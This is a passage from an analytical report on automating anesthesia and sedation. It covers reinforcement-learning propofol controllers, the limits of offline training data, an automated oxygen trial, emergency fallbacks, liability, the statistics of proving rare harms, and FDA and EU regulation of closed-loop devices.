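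G = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the reward each minute is minus the distance between the BIS and 50, and γ is 0.9. Our 70-kilogram patient has a BIS of 32. If the software keeps the propofol dose the same, the reward is −18 every minute, and the return over four minutes is −61.9. If it cuts the dose, the rewards might be −18, −12, −5 and 0, which give a return of −32.9. The first minute's reward is the same either way because propofol wears off slowly, so the benefit of cutting the dose shows up only when later rewards are counted.

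The software has to learn to estimate these future rewards. In a common design, one neural network (the critic) estimates the return that each dose will bring, and a second network (the actor) learns to choose doses with high estimated returns. After each step, the critic moves its estimate toward the reward received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Over many steps, these updates lower the estimates for earlier doses that led to a bad outcome.

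According to Zaouter and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning controller for propofol that Moore and colleagues presented in 2011 overshot for shorter periods and settled faster than a PID controller. MIT News describes a later actor-critic system for propofol. Its senior researcher, the anesthesiologist Emery Brown, presents such software as a way for anesthesiologists to watch the patient more carefully, not as a replacement for them.

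#### Learning from old records

Training software by trial and error on patients would expose them to its errors, so developers train it in a simulator or on records of past treatment. Learning from records, called offline reinforcement learning, is unreliable for doses that the records don't include. If no anesthesiologist ever tripled the propofol at a BIS of 50, the records don't show what happens next. The critic still produces an estimate for that dose, and if that estimate happens to be too high, the actor will learn to choose it.

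*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) limits this problem by penalizing doses that differ from those clinicians gave. It uses records from 47,144 intensive-care stays to train two policies for dosing opioids, propofol and two other kinds of sedative. Policy A's reward depended only on reducing pain, while Policy B's also included a penalty if the patient died during the stay or within 30 days of discharge.

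The penalty for a death was ten times the penalty for the worst possible pain throughout the stay. Without discounting, such a policy would raise a patient's risk of death by up to 10 percentage points to prevent that pain. The discount factor γ of 0.99 per hour weakens the penalty for death further, because at admission a death recorded at the end of a 100-hour stay counts for only 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 percent, of its full value. Few doctors would state such a trade-off explicitly, but a reinforcement-learning developer has to set one numerically, even if only by accepting a default.

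The researchers measured how closely each policy's doses matched those clinicians had given in stays kept out of training; neither policy was used to treat patients. Patients whose treatment was closer to policy A reported less pain but died more often (a correlation of 0.119). Those whose treatment was closer to policy B also reported less pain and died less often (−0.316). For patients with many other diseases, policy A tended to recommend more opioid and less propofol, while policy B tended to recommend the reverse.

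The records can't establish that policy B would save lives. If doctors give dying patients generous doses of opioid for comfort, a policy that gives the sickest patients more opioid will most closely match the care of patients who were going to die anyway, even if the opioid harmed nobody. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this confounding and call their findings preliminary. The study still provides a good argument against basing the reward only on monitor readings. A propofol controller rewarded only on the BIS is not penalized for a dose that holds the BIS at 50 while damaging the kidneys.

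#### When the timing in the records is wrong

Even a correct reward doesn't help if events are in the wrong order in the records. Clinicians act at irregular times, but most reinforcement learning software needs regular time steps, so researchers often average the data into fixed windows. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested the effects of this averaging using insulin infusions.

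Grouping patient records into fixed time windows can reverse the order of a reading and the treatment it prompted. For example, a patient's glucose might spike at 10:20 and a nurse might raise the insulin at 10:34. With one-hour windows, researchers commonly pair the 10:00 to 11:00 dose with glucose readings from the hour before, so that the software doesn't use readings taken after the dose. The spike then appears to follow the insulin increase. In real intensive-care records, this reversal affected more than 70 percent of the cases in which staff changed the insulin after a high or low glucose reading. The same could happen with propofol. If the BIS jumps to 65 when the surgeon cuts and the anesthesiologist raises the dose 30 seconds later, one-minute windows could make the extra propofol appear to cause the rise in BIS.

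Frost and colleagues then trained software to control insulin, using data from simulated diabetic patients. Training on averaged data cut performance by up to 60 percent compared with the original data. When the data were averaged over four-hour windows, the software did worse than the policy it had learned from. The usual check on past records did not reveal this, because it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the software achieved when it controlled the simulated patients' insulin.

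Checks on data with the original timing were fairly accurate, so testing on past records isn't always misleading. The simulation was also simpler than a hospital, with decisions at random intervals. But researchers often put data into regular time steps. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used such data, and only three tested the software prospectively in people. The intensive-care sedation study also used hourly steps.

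Anesthesia monitors record every few seconds, which helps with the averaging problem but creates another. An anesthesiologist might set a propofol rate and leave it for 12 minutes. If a developer divides that period into 5-second steps, the record contains 144 separate decisions to keep the same dose. In the insulin simulation, splitting decisions this way also produced worse controllers, perhaps because each extra decision is another chance for the controller to drift into a state that the training data don't cover.

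### Why oxygen is an easier task

The SAVE-O2 AI trial, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, tested a device with a much simpler job. The O2matic PRO100 reads blood oxygen from a finger clip and adjusts the flow of oxygen through a mask or nasal tube. The trial included 300 adults at four American hospitals. CU Anschutz (2026), the university that led it, reports that patients spent 85 percent of the time in their target range with the device and 63 percent with manual adjustment.

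The device had several advantages over a propofol controller. It adjusted one treatment using one measurement, and that measurement was close to what matters, whereas consciousness has to be inferred from brain waves. The patients were also breathing for themselves. Mistakes usually did little harm for a while, since the acceptable range was 90 to 96 percent and a few minutes at 98 would rarely hurt anyone. Usual care was also easier to improve on, because staff on general wards typically checked oxygen every 4 to 8 hours, while an anesthesiologist is in the room all the time.

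Most of the improvement came from avoiding too much oxygen. Patients spent 9.2 percent of the time above 96 percent with the device and 29.1 percent without it, according to an appraisal of the trial by Critical Care Reviews (2026). Time below 88 percent fell from 3.6 to 2.0 percent. The trial found no clear difference in respiratory failure, time in hospital or deaths, but it was too small to settle any of these.

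Patient selection also made the task easier. Of 2,663 people screened, researchers excluded 1,455 who would probably soon need no oxygen and 252 who would probably need stronger breathing support. These exclusions made sense for a trial, but they removed many of the people whose condition was about to change. The device also had clear operating limits, because staff took over if a patient needed more than 15 liters of oxygen a minute or a ventilator.

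While one patient slept, a poor signal led the PRO100 to raise the flow to 15 liters a minute, and the patient had a nosebleed. A propofol controller that responded to a bad signal by going to its maximum rate could stop the patient's breathing. The hospitals kept a second oxygen sensor on each patient, connected to central monitoring, because the PRO100's own alarm sounded only in the room. The PRO100 does not meet the definition of autonomous delivery because it did not handle its own sensor failure and people remained the fallback, although they did not have to be at the bedside.

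The second sensor also revealed a bias that affects anesthesia trials. Automation increased time in target by 28 percentage points when measured with the device's own sensor, but by only 14 when measured with the hospital's. A controller responds to its own sensor's readings, including the errors, so its performance will look better on that sensor than on any other. A BIS-guided controller has the same advantage when its time in target is measured with the same BIS monitor, and an independent measure of depth would probably show a smaller benefit.

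### What would have to replace the clinician

Removing the last clinician requires both good dose adjustment and a way to handle emergencies in which the dose is not the main problem.

#### Breathing

Airway rescue is the most urgent. A rough calculation from textbook values shows how urgent. After a normal breath out, an adult's lungs hold about 2.5 liters of gas, of which about 14 percent is oxygen, and the body uses about 0.25 liters of oxygen a minute. If breathing stops, that supply lasts at most

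2.5 × 0.14 / 0.25 = 1.4 minutes.

If the patient has been breathing pure oxygen, the gas in their lungs may be 88 percent oxygen, enough to last almost 9 minutes after breathing stops. This makes giving oxygen beforehand the easiest fallback. But it keeps the finger sensor reading normal for minutes after the last breath, so the machine must also measure exhaled carbon dioxide to detect that breathing has stopped.

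A breathing problem has to be treated as well as noticed, and a drug pump can't lift a jaw or hold a mask. A machine for light sedation could stop the drug, sound an alarm and prompt the patient to breathe. That will often be enough, but not when the patient is too deeply sedated to respond and their tongue has blocked their throat. Both ciprofol trials exclude people with sleep apnea or a high body mass index, who are more likely to have this blockage and run out of oxygen sooner. A hospital that relied on the trials' results would have to exclude the same people.

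Machines that insert breathing tubes exist, as do programs that recognize a crisis and suggest treatment. Zaouter and colleagues note that researchers still have to test such machines together with drug-dosing systems and in large numbers of patients.

#### Bleeding and allergy

If an artery tears, the machine would detect the fall in blood pressure and perhaps a rise in heart rate. It could stop giving drugs that lower the pressure, start fluid and alert staff. Somebody would still have to fetch blood for transfusion, check it and hang it, and the surgeon would have to know that the patient is in trouble. An autonomous system would need a guaranteed response from the surgical team, but the surgeon would already be busy with the bleeding.

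On the monitor, a severe allergic reaction can look like the effect of too much propofol, because both lower blood pressure. A designer could load epinephrine, the main treatment for the reaction, into a spare pump, but a large dose could send the pressure dangerously high if propofol had caused the fall. If the machine delayed treatment until the cause was certain, an allergic patient might suffer a cardiac arrest. To tell the two apart, an anesthesiologist looks for a rash, listens to the chest and remembers that the antibiotic went in two minutes ago. A machine would need all that information in a form it could read.

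#### Lines, sensors and a safe state

Some equipment failures are easier to guard against. Engineers can duplicate a sensor, as the oxygen trial did, and have the controller stop increasing the dose when the two sensors disagree. Duplicating the drip is harder. If the only needle slips out, the machine can't give any intravenous drug, including any that would rescue the patient, so staff would have to place a second needle before starting. During general anesthesia, an inhaled drug could back up propofol if the ventilator works and the patient already has a breathing tube.

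When the machine detects a fault it can't fix, it must have a safe way to respond. For light sedation, it can stop the drug and let the patient wake, as Sedasys did. Waking takes time, and if the pump stops soon after a loading dose, sedation deepens before it lightens because the drug concentration in the brain is still rising toward the concentration in the blood. A careful design would give the loading dose slowly enough that stopping at any moment is safe.

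A machine delivering general anesthesia cannot safely stop mid-operation, so after a fault it would have to keep running at reduced capacity until the operation could end. That requires a separate power supply, a second way of keeping the patient unconscious, ventilation, control of blood pressure, and a surgeon who can close the wound within a known time. No published system meets all these requirements. With present designs, autonomous delivery looks feasible only for light sedation in healthy adults, where the blocked airway is still an unsolved problem.

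### Who answers for harm

If an anesthesiologist supervises the system, an injured patient can claim that the anesthesiologist did not act as a reasonable colleague would have. Without supervision, a claim would more naturally concern the product, such as a defective design or a missing warning, or the hospital's decision to use it for that patient.

Shifting the claim to the manufacturer doesn't guarantee that the patient can win it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's manufacturer. Sedasys had that approval. A patient injured by a similar machine with no clinician present might therefore struggle to sue the manufacturer and have no negligent clinician to sue. By contrast, the European Union's 2024 product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product.

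Abramoff and colleagues define autonomous medical AI partly by its creator's acceptance of liability, which offers a way around the gap. If the maker agrees in advance to accept liability for the machine's decisions, the patient knows whom to turn to, and the maker has a financial reason to keep the operating envelope narrow. But this promise is worth little without insurance, because a small company may not have the money to pay for a fault that injures people in 50 hospitals.

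Romero-Hernández and Camara would avoid the transfer by limiting reinforcement-learning systems in intensive care to decision support, which leaves the clinician responsible. This is reasonable for software that suggests an hourly dose, because a doctor has time to reject the suggestion, but it works less well for a controller that changes the dose every 5 seconds. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A nurse told to supervise six sedation machines would be in that position.

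Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame when a learning system does something that nobody could have foreseen. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it would be unfair to blame the makers or users of such a machine, because they had too little control over its behavior. Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people have enough ways of holding one another responsible to cover these cases. In anesthesia, Matthias's argument seems weak for most of the failures considered here. A developer may be unable to predict a particular dose from a neural network, but can predict that needles slip out, sensors fail and patients stop breathing. If a machine can't cope with these events, people still choose whether to sell it for use without a clinician.

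Responsibility could then fall on whoever controlled the part that went wrong. If the needle slips out and the controller keeps pumping, the maker should answer for a design that didn't check for this. The hospital should answer if it used the machine on someone with sleep apnea against the instructions, or had nobody near enough to respond to the alarm. A nurse would share the blame for hearing the alarm and ignoring it, but not for missing it because the hospital had sent them to another room.

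## How much evidence would show that a system is safe

Calling a propofol controller safe might mean that it holds the BIS near the target, that patients recover better, or that it very rarely injures anyone. Good control is the easiest to show, because each patient supplies hundreds of BIS readings, so a trial of 100 or 200 people can compare two methods well. Showing better recovery takes more patients. Trials of delirium, a state of confusion common in older people after surgery, have enrolled roughly 500 to 1,200. Deaths from the anesthetic are so rare that a trial of 1,000 people would probably record none even if the controller made them ten times as common.

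### What time in target leaves out

Time in target is a surrogate endpoint, so it can stand in for patient benefit only if improving it makes patients better off and the controller can't hurt them in ways the BIS doesn't measure. But a patient who is awake and paralyzed for 10 minutes of a three-hour operation can still be in target for 94 percent of the time, which is better than most controllers average. A controller can also keep the BIS at 50 while the patient's blood pressure falls.

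The main gain in the 2026 meta-analysis, less time below a BIS of 40, helps patients only if deep anesthesia harms them. *Protocol for the BAG-RECALL clinical trial* reports that in an older trial, B-Unaware, patients who spent longer with a BIS below 45 were more likely to die, but guiding the anesthetic by BIS did not reduce deaths. Perhaps frail patients tend to have low readings and also die more often, in which case raising the reading wouldn't save them. *The effect of anesthetic depth on postoperative delirium in older adults* pooled three trials with 6,949 patients and found no significant difference in long-term deaths between deep and light anesthesia (odds ratio 1.12, 95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.35).

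The results on delirium conflict. *EEG‐guided anesthetic titration and perioperative cognitive disorders* (Evered, 2025) reports a trial of 515 at-risk patients in which 19 percent became delirious after light anesthesia and 28 percent after deep anesthesia. But *Electroencephalography-Guided Anesthesia and Delirium in Older Adults After Cardiac Surgery* (Deschamps, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 1,140 people at four Canadian hospitals that found no reduction in delirium when clinicians used the EEG to avoid excessive anesthesia. Investigators at WashU Medicine suggested that pain and inflammation from the surgery are more likely causes.

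Pooling the trials hasn't settled whether EEG-guided anesthesia reduces postoperative delirium. *Effect of electroencephalogram-guided anesthesia on postoperative delirium in older adults after surgery* combined 12 trials with 7,441 patients and found less delirium with EEG guidance, but it rated the certainty as low and gives the relative risk as 0.76 in one place and 0.85 in another. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of EEG-guided anesthetic depth monitoring on delirium incidence*, found no significant reduction among elderly patients. Nobody can therefore calculate how many cases of delirium 20 fewer minutes of deep anesthesia would prevent.

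How well a monitor prevents awareness during surgery depends on what it is compared with. *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention* recounts that bispectral index (BIS) monitoring cut awareness by 82 percent compared with routine care in high-risk patients in the B-Aware trial. In the B-Unaware trial, BIS monitoring did no better than an alarm on the concentration of anesthetic gas in the breath. Anesthesiologists have no equally routine way to measure propofol in a patient, so the second result may not apply to propofol controllers.

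Time in target is still useful for rejecting bad controllers. A controller that leaves patients at a BIS of 20 or 80 for an hour can be rejected without a larger trial.

### How often serious harm happens now

The published rate of awareness depends heavily on how researchers look for it. The British audit of 141 awareness reports, published in 2014, relied on patients coming forward and found about 1 case in 19,600 anesthetics, or 1 in 8,000 when patients received a muscle relaxant. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* puts the rate at about 1 in 1,000 in studies that interview every patient. The large British trial by Jhanji, Booth and colleagues (2026), *Total Intravenous vs Volatile Inhalational Anesthesia for Major Noncardiac Surgery*, is consistent with the higher rate, with two certain or probable cases among 2,508 patients. Both patients had received propofol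 infusions, but two cases would fall in the same group half the time by chance.

*Safety of anaesthesia* (2024), a review by the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA), reports 164 anesthesia-related deaths among 10,495,876 anesthetics given in six Australian states and territories from 2018 to 2020, or 1 in 63,999. The two preceding reports put the rate at about 1 in 57,000. Most of the patients who died were already ill, and reviewers attributed only 30 of the deaths wholly to the anesthesia, or about 1 in 350,000 anesthetics.

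Even these figures are uncertain. New South Wales recorded 1 anesthesia-related death per 31,000 anesthetics, while the other five jurisdictions together recorded 1 per 245,000. A true eightfold difference in safety is hard to believe, and ANZCA notes that the committees have different rules about which deaths clinicians must report. A regulator who compared a machine's record with the wrong jurisdiction's figure could judge the machine safer or more dangerous than it is.

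Of the 30 deaths wholly attributable to anesthesia, 15 followed the inhalation of stomach contents and nine followed severe allergic reactions. Better propofol dosing would have prevented few if any of the 30, so even a supervised controller that dosed perfectly could leave the rate of such deaths about the same. A system that removed the anesthesiologist could raise it, because someone has to clear the airway after a patient inhales stomach contents and give epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction.

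### The rule of three

A clean record sets an upper limit on the rate of harm. Let p be the true rate, and assume that each case is independent of the others. Each patient escapes harm with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

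When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

| Cases without harm | Upper limit on the rate | Compared with awareness | Compared with anesthesia-related death (1 in 63,999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | Three times the rate found by interview | 192 times the current rate |
| 57,000 | 1 in 19,000 | About the rate found by spontaneous report | 3.4 times the current rate |
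| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Well below either rate | About two thirds of the current rate |

It would take 192,000 cases without a death to bring the limit down to the current death rate. Clinicians at the University of Michigan, with end-tidal control available, used it 6,755 times in 18 months. At that pace, one center would need about 43 years.

A system exactly as safe as present care would average three deaths in 192,000 cases and have only a 5 percent chance of having none, so a regulator who required zero deaths would reject nearly every system that merely matched an anesthesiologist. Allowing one or two deaths is fairer but requires more cases, because the upper confidence limit on the death rate rises to about 4.7/n after one death and 6.3/n after two, where n is the number of cases.

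The 2026 meta-analysis covered 1,898 patients, but Eichhorn's summary does not give the number who received automated delivery or any count of awareness or deaths. As an illustration only, if half of them (949) had automated delivery and none was aware during surgery, the upper limit on the rate of awareness would be 1 in 316. The data could not then rule out that controllers had tripled the rate of awareness found by interviewing patients. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems* reports 706 patients in the automated groups of its 20 studies. If none of them was aware, the limit is 1 in 235.

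Researchers sometimes conclude too much from finding no cases. *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring* reports a 200-patient trial in which no patient was aware during anesthesia, and the investigators took this as confirming a very low rate of awareness. By the rule of three, the result is consistent with a rate of up to 1.5 percent, which is 15 times the 0.1 percent found in interviews.

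Finding no cases in a much larger group can also mislead. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* describes a trial of hospital policies on benzodiazepine sedatives in which none of 19,768 patients spontaneously reported awareness. At the British audit's rate, a trial of this size would produce one report on average, and none more than a third of the time. At the interview rate, about 20 of these patients would have been aware without telling anyone, and the rule would miss them because it counts only detected harm.

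The limit on harm estimated from past cases also applies only to conditions like those in which the cases took place, so a record of supervised cases without harm does not show how much harm the system could cause without a supervisor.

### Accepting a small loss

A new system might be worth having even if it were slightly worse than an anesthesiologist, for example where anesthesiologists are scarce. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand on a margin, the largest loss in performance they would accept. They call the system non-inferior only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss. The AsisTIVA trial used a margin of 5 percentage points of adequate control.

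For a yes-or-no harm, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 6.2 × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²,

where p is the expected rate in both groups and Δ is the margin. The 6.2 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of success and a one-sided 95 percent limit. Jhanji and colleagues planned on 3.8 percent of patients dying within 90 days and a margin of 1.9 percentage points. The formula gives about 1,250 per group, which is what they enrolled.

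Far fewer patients died than the investigators had assumed, 1.1 percent with propofol and 1.6 percent with inhaled anesthesia. The margin of 1.9 percentage points would therefore have allowed the death rate to more than double from 1.6 percent. The confidence interval happened to exclude any increase above about half a percentage point, so the result is more reassuring than the margin alone would suggest. But a margin that seems strict during planning can turn out to be very loose if fewer patients die than expected.

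Awareness needs the same care. *Trajectories of Recovery after Intravenous propofol versus inhaled VolatilE anaesthesia (THRIVE)* (2025), the protocol for an American trial of 13,000 patients, allows up to 0.2 percentage points more definite awareness with propofol than with inhaled drugs. If the rate with inhaled drugs is 1 in 1,000, propofol could triple it, adding 2,000 cases per million anesthetics, and stay within that margin.

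An ordinary trial is too small to compare death rates reliably. Under the formula, a trial would need about 3.2 million patients per group to rule out a 50 percent increase over a death rate of 1 in 64,000. The two groups together would equal nearly two years of all the anesthetics in the Australian count.

Small increases in harm can also add up when each arrangement is compared only with the one before. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 10,000 patients suffer serious harm with manual dosing. A hospital moves to an advisory system, then to supervised closed-loop delivery, then to one clinician watching several rooms, and finally to autonomous delivery. It accepts each change if trials show that the rate of serious harm rises by less than 50 percent. If each change actually raises the rate by 30 percent, all four will probably pass large enough trials, and the rate will nearly triple,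 rising from 10 to 13, 17, 22 and finally 29 per 10,000.

Gating is open to this problem because losses can accumulate across its stages. Regulators could limit the total loss, but keeping four steps within 50 percent overall means a margin of about 11 percent for each, which requires trials 22 times as large as a 50 percent margin would. Comparing every stage with the original manual care allows smaller trials, but the clinicians in the comparison group then need regular practice in dosing by hand.

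### Patients the average hides

Suppose manual dosing would harm 19 of 9,500 robust patients and 5 of 500 frail ones, while a controller would harm 10 of the robust patients and 12 of the frail ones. The controller would reduce the total number harmed from 24 to 22 but more than double the risk for frail patients.

Anesthesia-related deaths are concentrated among older and sicker patients, so it matters in practice which patients a trial includes. In ANZCA's count, only 7 of the 164 deaths were in patients who were healthy or had mild disease, although such patients had most of the procedures. Even if they had only half, their risk would have been about 1 in 750,000, compared with about 1 in 33,000 for everyone else. People over 70 accounted for 82 percent of the deaths, and ANZCA's *Safety of Anaesthesia 2018 to 2020 report released* (2024) reports that 75 percent were related to emergency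 surgery. Only four of the 120 patients in the AsisTIVA trial were severely ill, so almost all of its participants were very unlikely to die from any anesthetic.

Even trials of older patients include few frail ones. Jhanji and colleagues recruited people aged 50 or over at 49 hospitals but had only 46 frail patients in each group. If none of 46 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 6.5 percent.

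Infants are a more extreme case. In *Distribution and outcomes of paediatric anaesthesia services in Sweden*, babies under 3 months were 9.1 percent of the children who had anesthesia but 54 percent of those who died within 24 hours, so their risk was about 12 times that of the other children. These deaths were from all causes, and more than a third were connected with heart procedures, so they don't measure how dangerous the anesthetic was. They still show which children have little reserve if a controller makes a mistake.

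The evidence needed also depends on the kind of anesthetic. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) gives the British audit's rate of awareness as 1 in 8,000 with a muscle relaxant and 1 in 136,000 without one. Paralyzed patients are also the ones whom awareness traumatizes. A developer who tested a controller mostly in unparalyzed patients could report a rate 17 times too low for paralyzed ones.

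#### Cases from one hospital

The rule of three assumes independent cases, but patients at one hospital share staff, habits, equipment and software settings. A fault might appear only with a particular make of monitor, used in 1 hospital in 20. A trial at ten hospitals would have a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none that use it, and the fault would then go undetected whether the trial ran to 57,000 cases or 300,000. A trial with fewer cases spread over 60 hospitals would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, by the rule of three applied to hospitals instead of patients.

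Milder similarities shrink the evidence as well. Statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per hospital and ρ measures how alike cases at the same hospital are. With 5,700 cases at each of ten hospitals and a ρ of only 0.001, 57,000 cases are worth about 8,500 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 1 in 19,000 to roughly 1 in 2,800. (The correction is approximate for events this rare.)

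### Getting by with fewer cases

Nobody will run a trial of a propofol pump on 6 million patients, so developers need other kinds of evidence. Each kind depends on an assumption that would not be necessary if they could just count injured patients.

Near misses are more common than injuries and can be used to estimate the injury rate. If a controller lets breathing falter dangerously in 10 of 10,000 sedations, and 1 such episode in 500 ends in injury, the estimated injury rate is 1 in 500,000. This assumes that the ratio of near misses to injuries is known and constant, but the ratio will change if the person who opened the airway in the other 499 episodes leaves the room. If 1 episode in 10 then ended in injury, the rate would be 1 in 10,000. For a real ratio of this kind, ANZCA cites reported death rates of 1.4 to 4.8 percent for severe allergic reactions around surgery, but those patients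 had an anesthesiologist treating them.

In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose, for example by pulling off an electrode while the controller runs on a simulated patient. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 operation in 1,000 and the controller handles it safely in all 300 tests. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper confidence limit is 1 percent for the controller's failure rate when the fault occurs, and about 1 in 100,000 operations for harm from that fault. Observing the fault 300 times in ordinary use would take about 300,000 operations. The calculation assumes that the testers know how often the fault occurs and that their version of it resembles the real one, and it leaves out unforeseen faults.

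Simulation without deliberate faults can run a million anesthetics overnight. If none of them causes harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm is 3 in a million for the simulated patients. That limit applies to real patients only if the model represents every kind of patient who might respond badly. If 1 real patient in 5,000 clears propofol in a way that the model leaves out, more runs won't show whether the system harms those patients. Simulation is better at finding failures than at estimating how rare they are, because an engineer can investigate a bad run without knowing how often that failure would occur in practice.

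Bayesian pooling borrows cases from an earlier version or a similar device. Suppose the old version of a controller had no injuries in 20,000 cases and the new one has had none in 5,000. Counting each old case as a fraction w of a new one gives

upper limit ≈ 3 / (5,000 + 20,000w).

The limit is 1 in 8,333 if the old cases count in full, 1 in 5,000 if they count for half, and 1 in 1,667 if they count for nothing. The weight w expresses how similar the two versions are, and choosing it is mostly a matter of judgment. A new alarm sound might justify a value close to 1, while removing the anesthesiologist would justify one close to 0.

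Monitored release gathers the missing cases during ordinary use, and existing registries make this cheaper. Jhanji and colleagues built their trial into a national British quality program that was already collecting the data, and *ETHER* proposes a European network for sharing data on surgery and anesthesia. Monitored release depends on staff recognizing harm, reporting it and stopping the system soon enough. A registry that relied on spontaneous reports might miss 19 of every 20 cases of awareness, judging by the gap between the audit and the interview studies.

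Even with perfect reporting, an increase in deaths would take a long time to detect. If a system made anesthesia-related deaths ten times as common, there would be one in every 6,400 cases on average, and it would take about 19,200 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Three deaths would be expected among that many patients, compared with 0.3 under ordinary care, and reviewers would still have to decide whether the machine had caused them.

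## Criteria for moving between stages, and for moving back

Nobody will collect 192,000 cases before each increase in a system's autonomy, so regulators and hospitals have to decide with less evidence, using criteria they set beforehand. Anesthesia has very few such criteria. American and European laws determine how closely regulators examine a closed-loop device before sale and what its maker must report afterwards, but a maker can apply to sell one without ever testing it in advisory use.

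### Rules, guidance and proposals

| Document | Force | Must a system first prove itself at a lower stage? |
|---|---|---|
| US device law and regulations | Binding | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | No |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | The agency's reading of binding law | No |
| FDA guidance on closed-loop devices | Recommendations | No |
| IEC 60601-1-10, a standard for closed-loop controllers | Voluntary, but recommended by the FDA | No |
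| DECIDE-AI | Reporting checklist for researchers | No |
| Massachusetts General Hospital's plans for automated intravenous anesthesia | Draft proposals | No |
| Utah's prescription-renewal program | Conditions of a state program | Yes |

The EU regulation classifies devices by risk. Its Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems in class III, the highest, when the device's own measurements largely determine the treatment. A propofol controller that reads the BIS would be in class III, and a notified body (an independent assessor) would have to certify it before sale. Rule 11 puts advisory software in the same class if decisions based on its advice could cause death or irreversible harm. A European maker may therefore save little regulatory effort by starting with an advisory system.

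In the United States, Congress exempted some decision-support software from FDA review if clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes a signal from a monitor, so a propofol adviser that uses the brain's electrical activity is still a medical device. In January 2026 the FDA eased its guidance for software that offers a single recommendation, but the agency can't change the law's exclusion for signals. A language model that answers an anesthesiologist's typed questions might be exempt, even though it can advise on far more than a propofol dose.

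The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices is more detailed, but makers may use any other approach that satisfies the law. The agency asks them to state which patients and settings the device is for, when clinicians should not use it, and how its decisions differ from usual care. For instance, a controller may use only the BIS, whereas an anesthesiologist considers the whole patient. The guidance also asks makers to define entrance criteria (the information needed to start automatic control), exit criteria (the information the user receives when it ends) and a fallback mode for faults. The FDA asks makers of machine-learning controllers to describe the training data and invites them to discuss their test plans individually, so a company with a reinforcement-learning controller has no published set of tests to pass.

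A system that has worked well as an adviser needs new tests before it delivers drugs, even if its dosing rule stays the same. Two of the FDA's recommendations apply to this step. The first is that makers should reassess the monitor for closed-loop use, because one that is accurate enough for a clinician to read may not be accurate enough to control a pump. The second concerns how often a dosing rule is applied, since a rule can behave differently at a different pace. The agency gives the example of a rule that researchers tested by adjusting an infusion once an hour, but that a controller applies more often. A propofol rule that worked as advice every ten minutes could cause an overdose if software applied it every five seconds, because each increase would come before the last one had taken effect.

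Under IEC 60601-1-10, the manufacturer specifies how fast the whole loop should reach a new target, how far it may overshoot, how long it should take to settle and how closely it should then follow the target. The manufacturer must also analyze disturbances, which for propofol would include the surgeon's first incision. The standard gives engineers a common way to describe performance, but the manufacturer still has to choose acceptable values and justify them.

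### How End-tidal Control won approval

In March 2022, the FDA granted premarket approval, its most demanding route, to GE HealthCare's End-tidal Control, which regulates both exhaled oxygen and anesthetic. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2022), reproduced in Innolitics' *Et Control*, describes the evidence the agency accepted. The tests progressed gradually, and none used the system in an advisory role.

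Engineers first tested the system on simulated patients and on the bench, with hardware and software failures included to check that the machine switched safely out of automatic control. They then tested the software on pigs. In 2014, a feasibility study at one site compared 15 patients on End-tidal Control with 13 whose clinicians adjusted the gases by hand. The main trial, in 2017 and 2018, made the same comparison at four sites, with 100 patients on End-tidal Control and 108 under manual control.

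In the main trial, the sites paused enrollment for four safety reviews, the first once at least 20 patients had been assigned to the software and the others at 50, 80 and 100 percent of enrollment. Two physicians with expertise in anesthesia and a biostatistician, all independent of the company, reviewed the safety data. Each time, they found no safety problem and recommended continuing.

The trial aimed to show that the software was no more than 5 percentage points worse than manual control at keeping gas concentrations within set limits. Investigators measured this against the target the clinician had recorded or set, and also against the level an algorithm inferred the clinician wanted, based on where the readings settled after a change.

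| Average share of steady periods within limits | End-tidal Control | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthetic, inferred target | 91.7% | 80.8% |
| Anesthetic, clinician's target | 98.0% | 45.9% |
| Oxygen, inferred target | 98.1% | 92.8% |
| Oxygen, clinician's target | 98.8% | 41.0% |

The software met the criterion whether performance was measured against the inferred target or the clinician's stated one, but using the stated target raised its advantage for the anesthetic from 11 percentage points to 52. An anesthesiologist might write down a target of 2 percent sevoflurane, see that the patient is doing well at 1.7 and leave the concentration there. Counting that as an error would exaggerate the software's advantage, so the inferred target is probably the fairer comparison.

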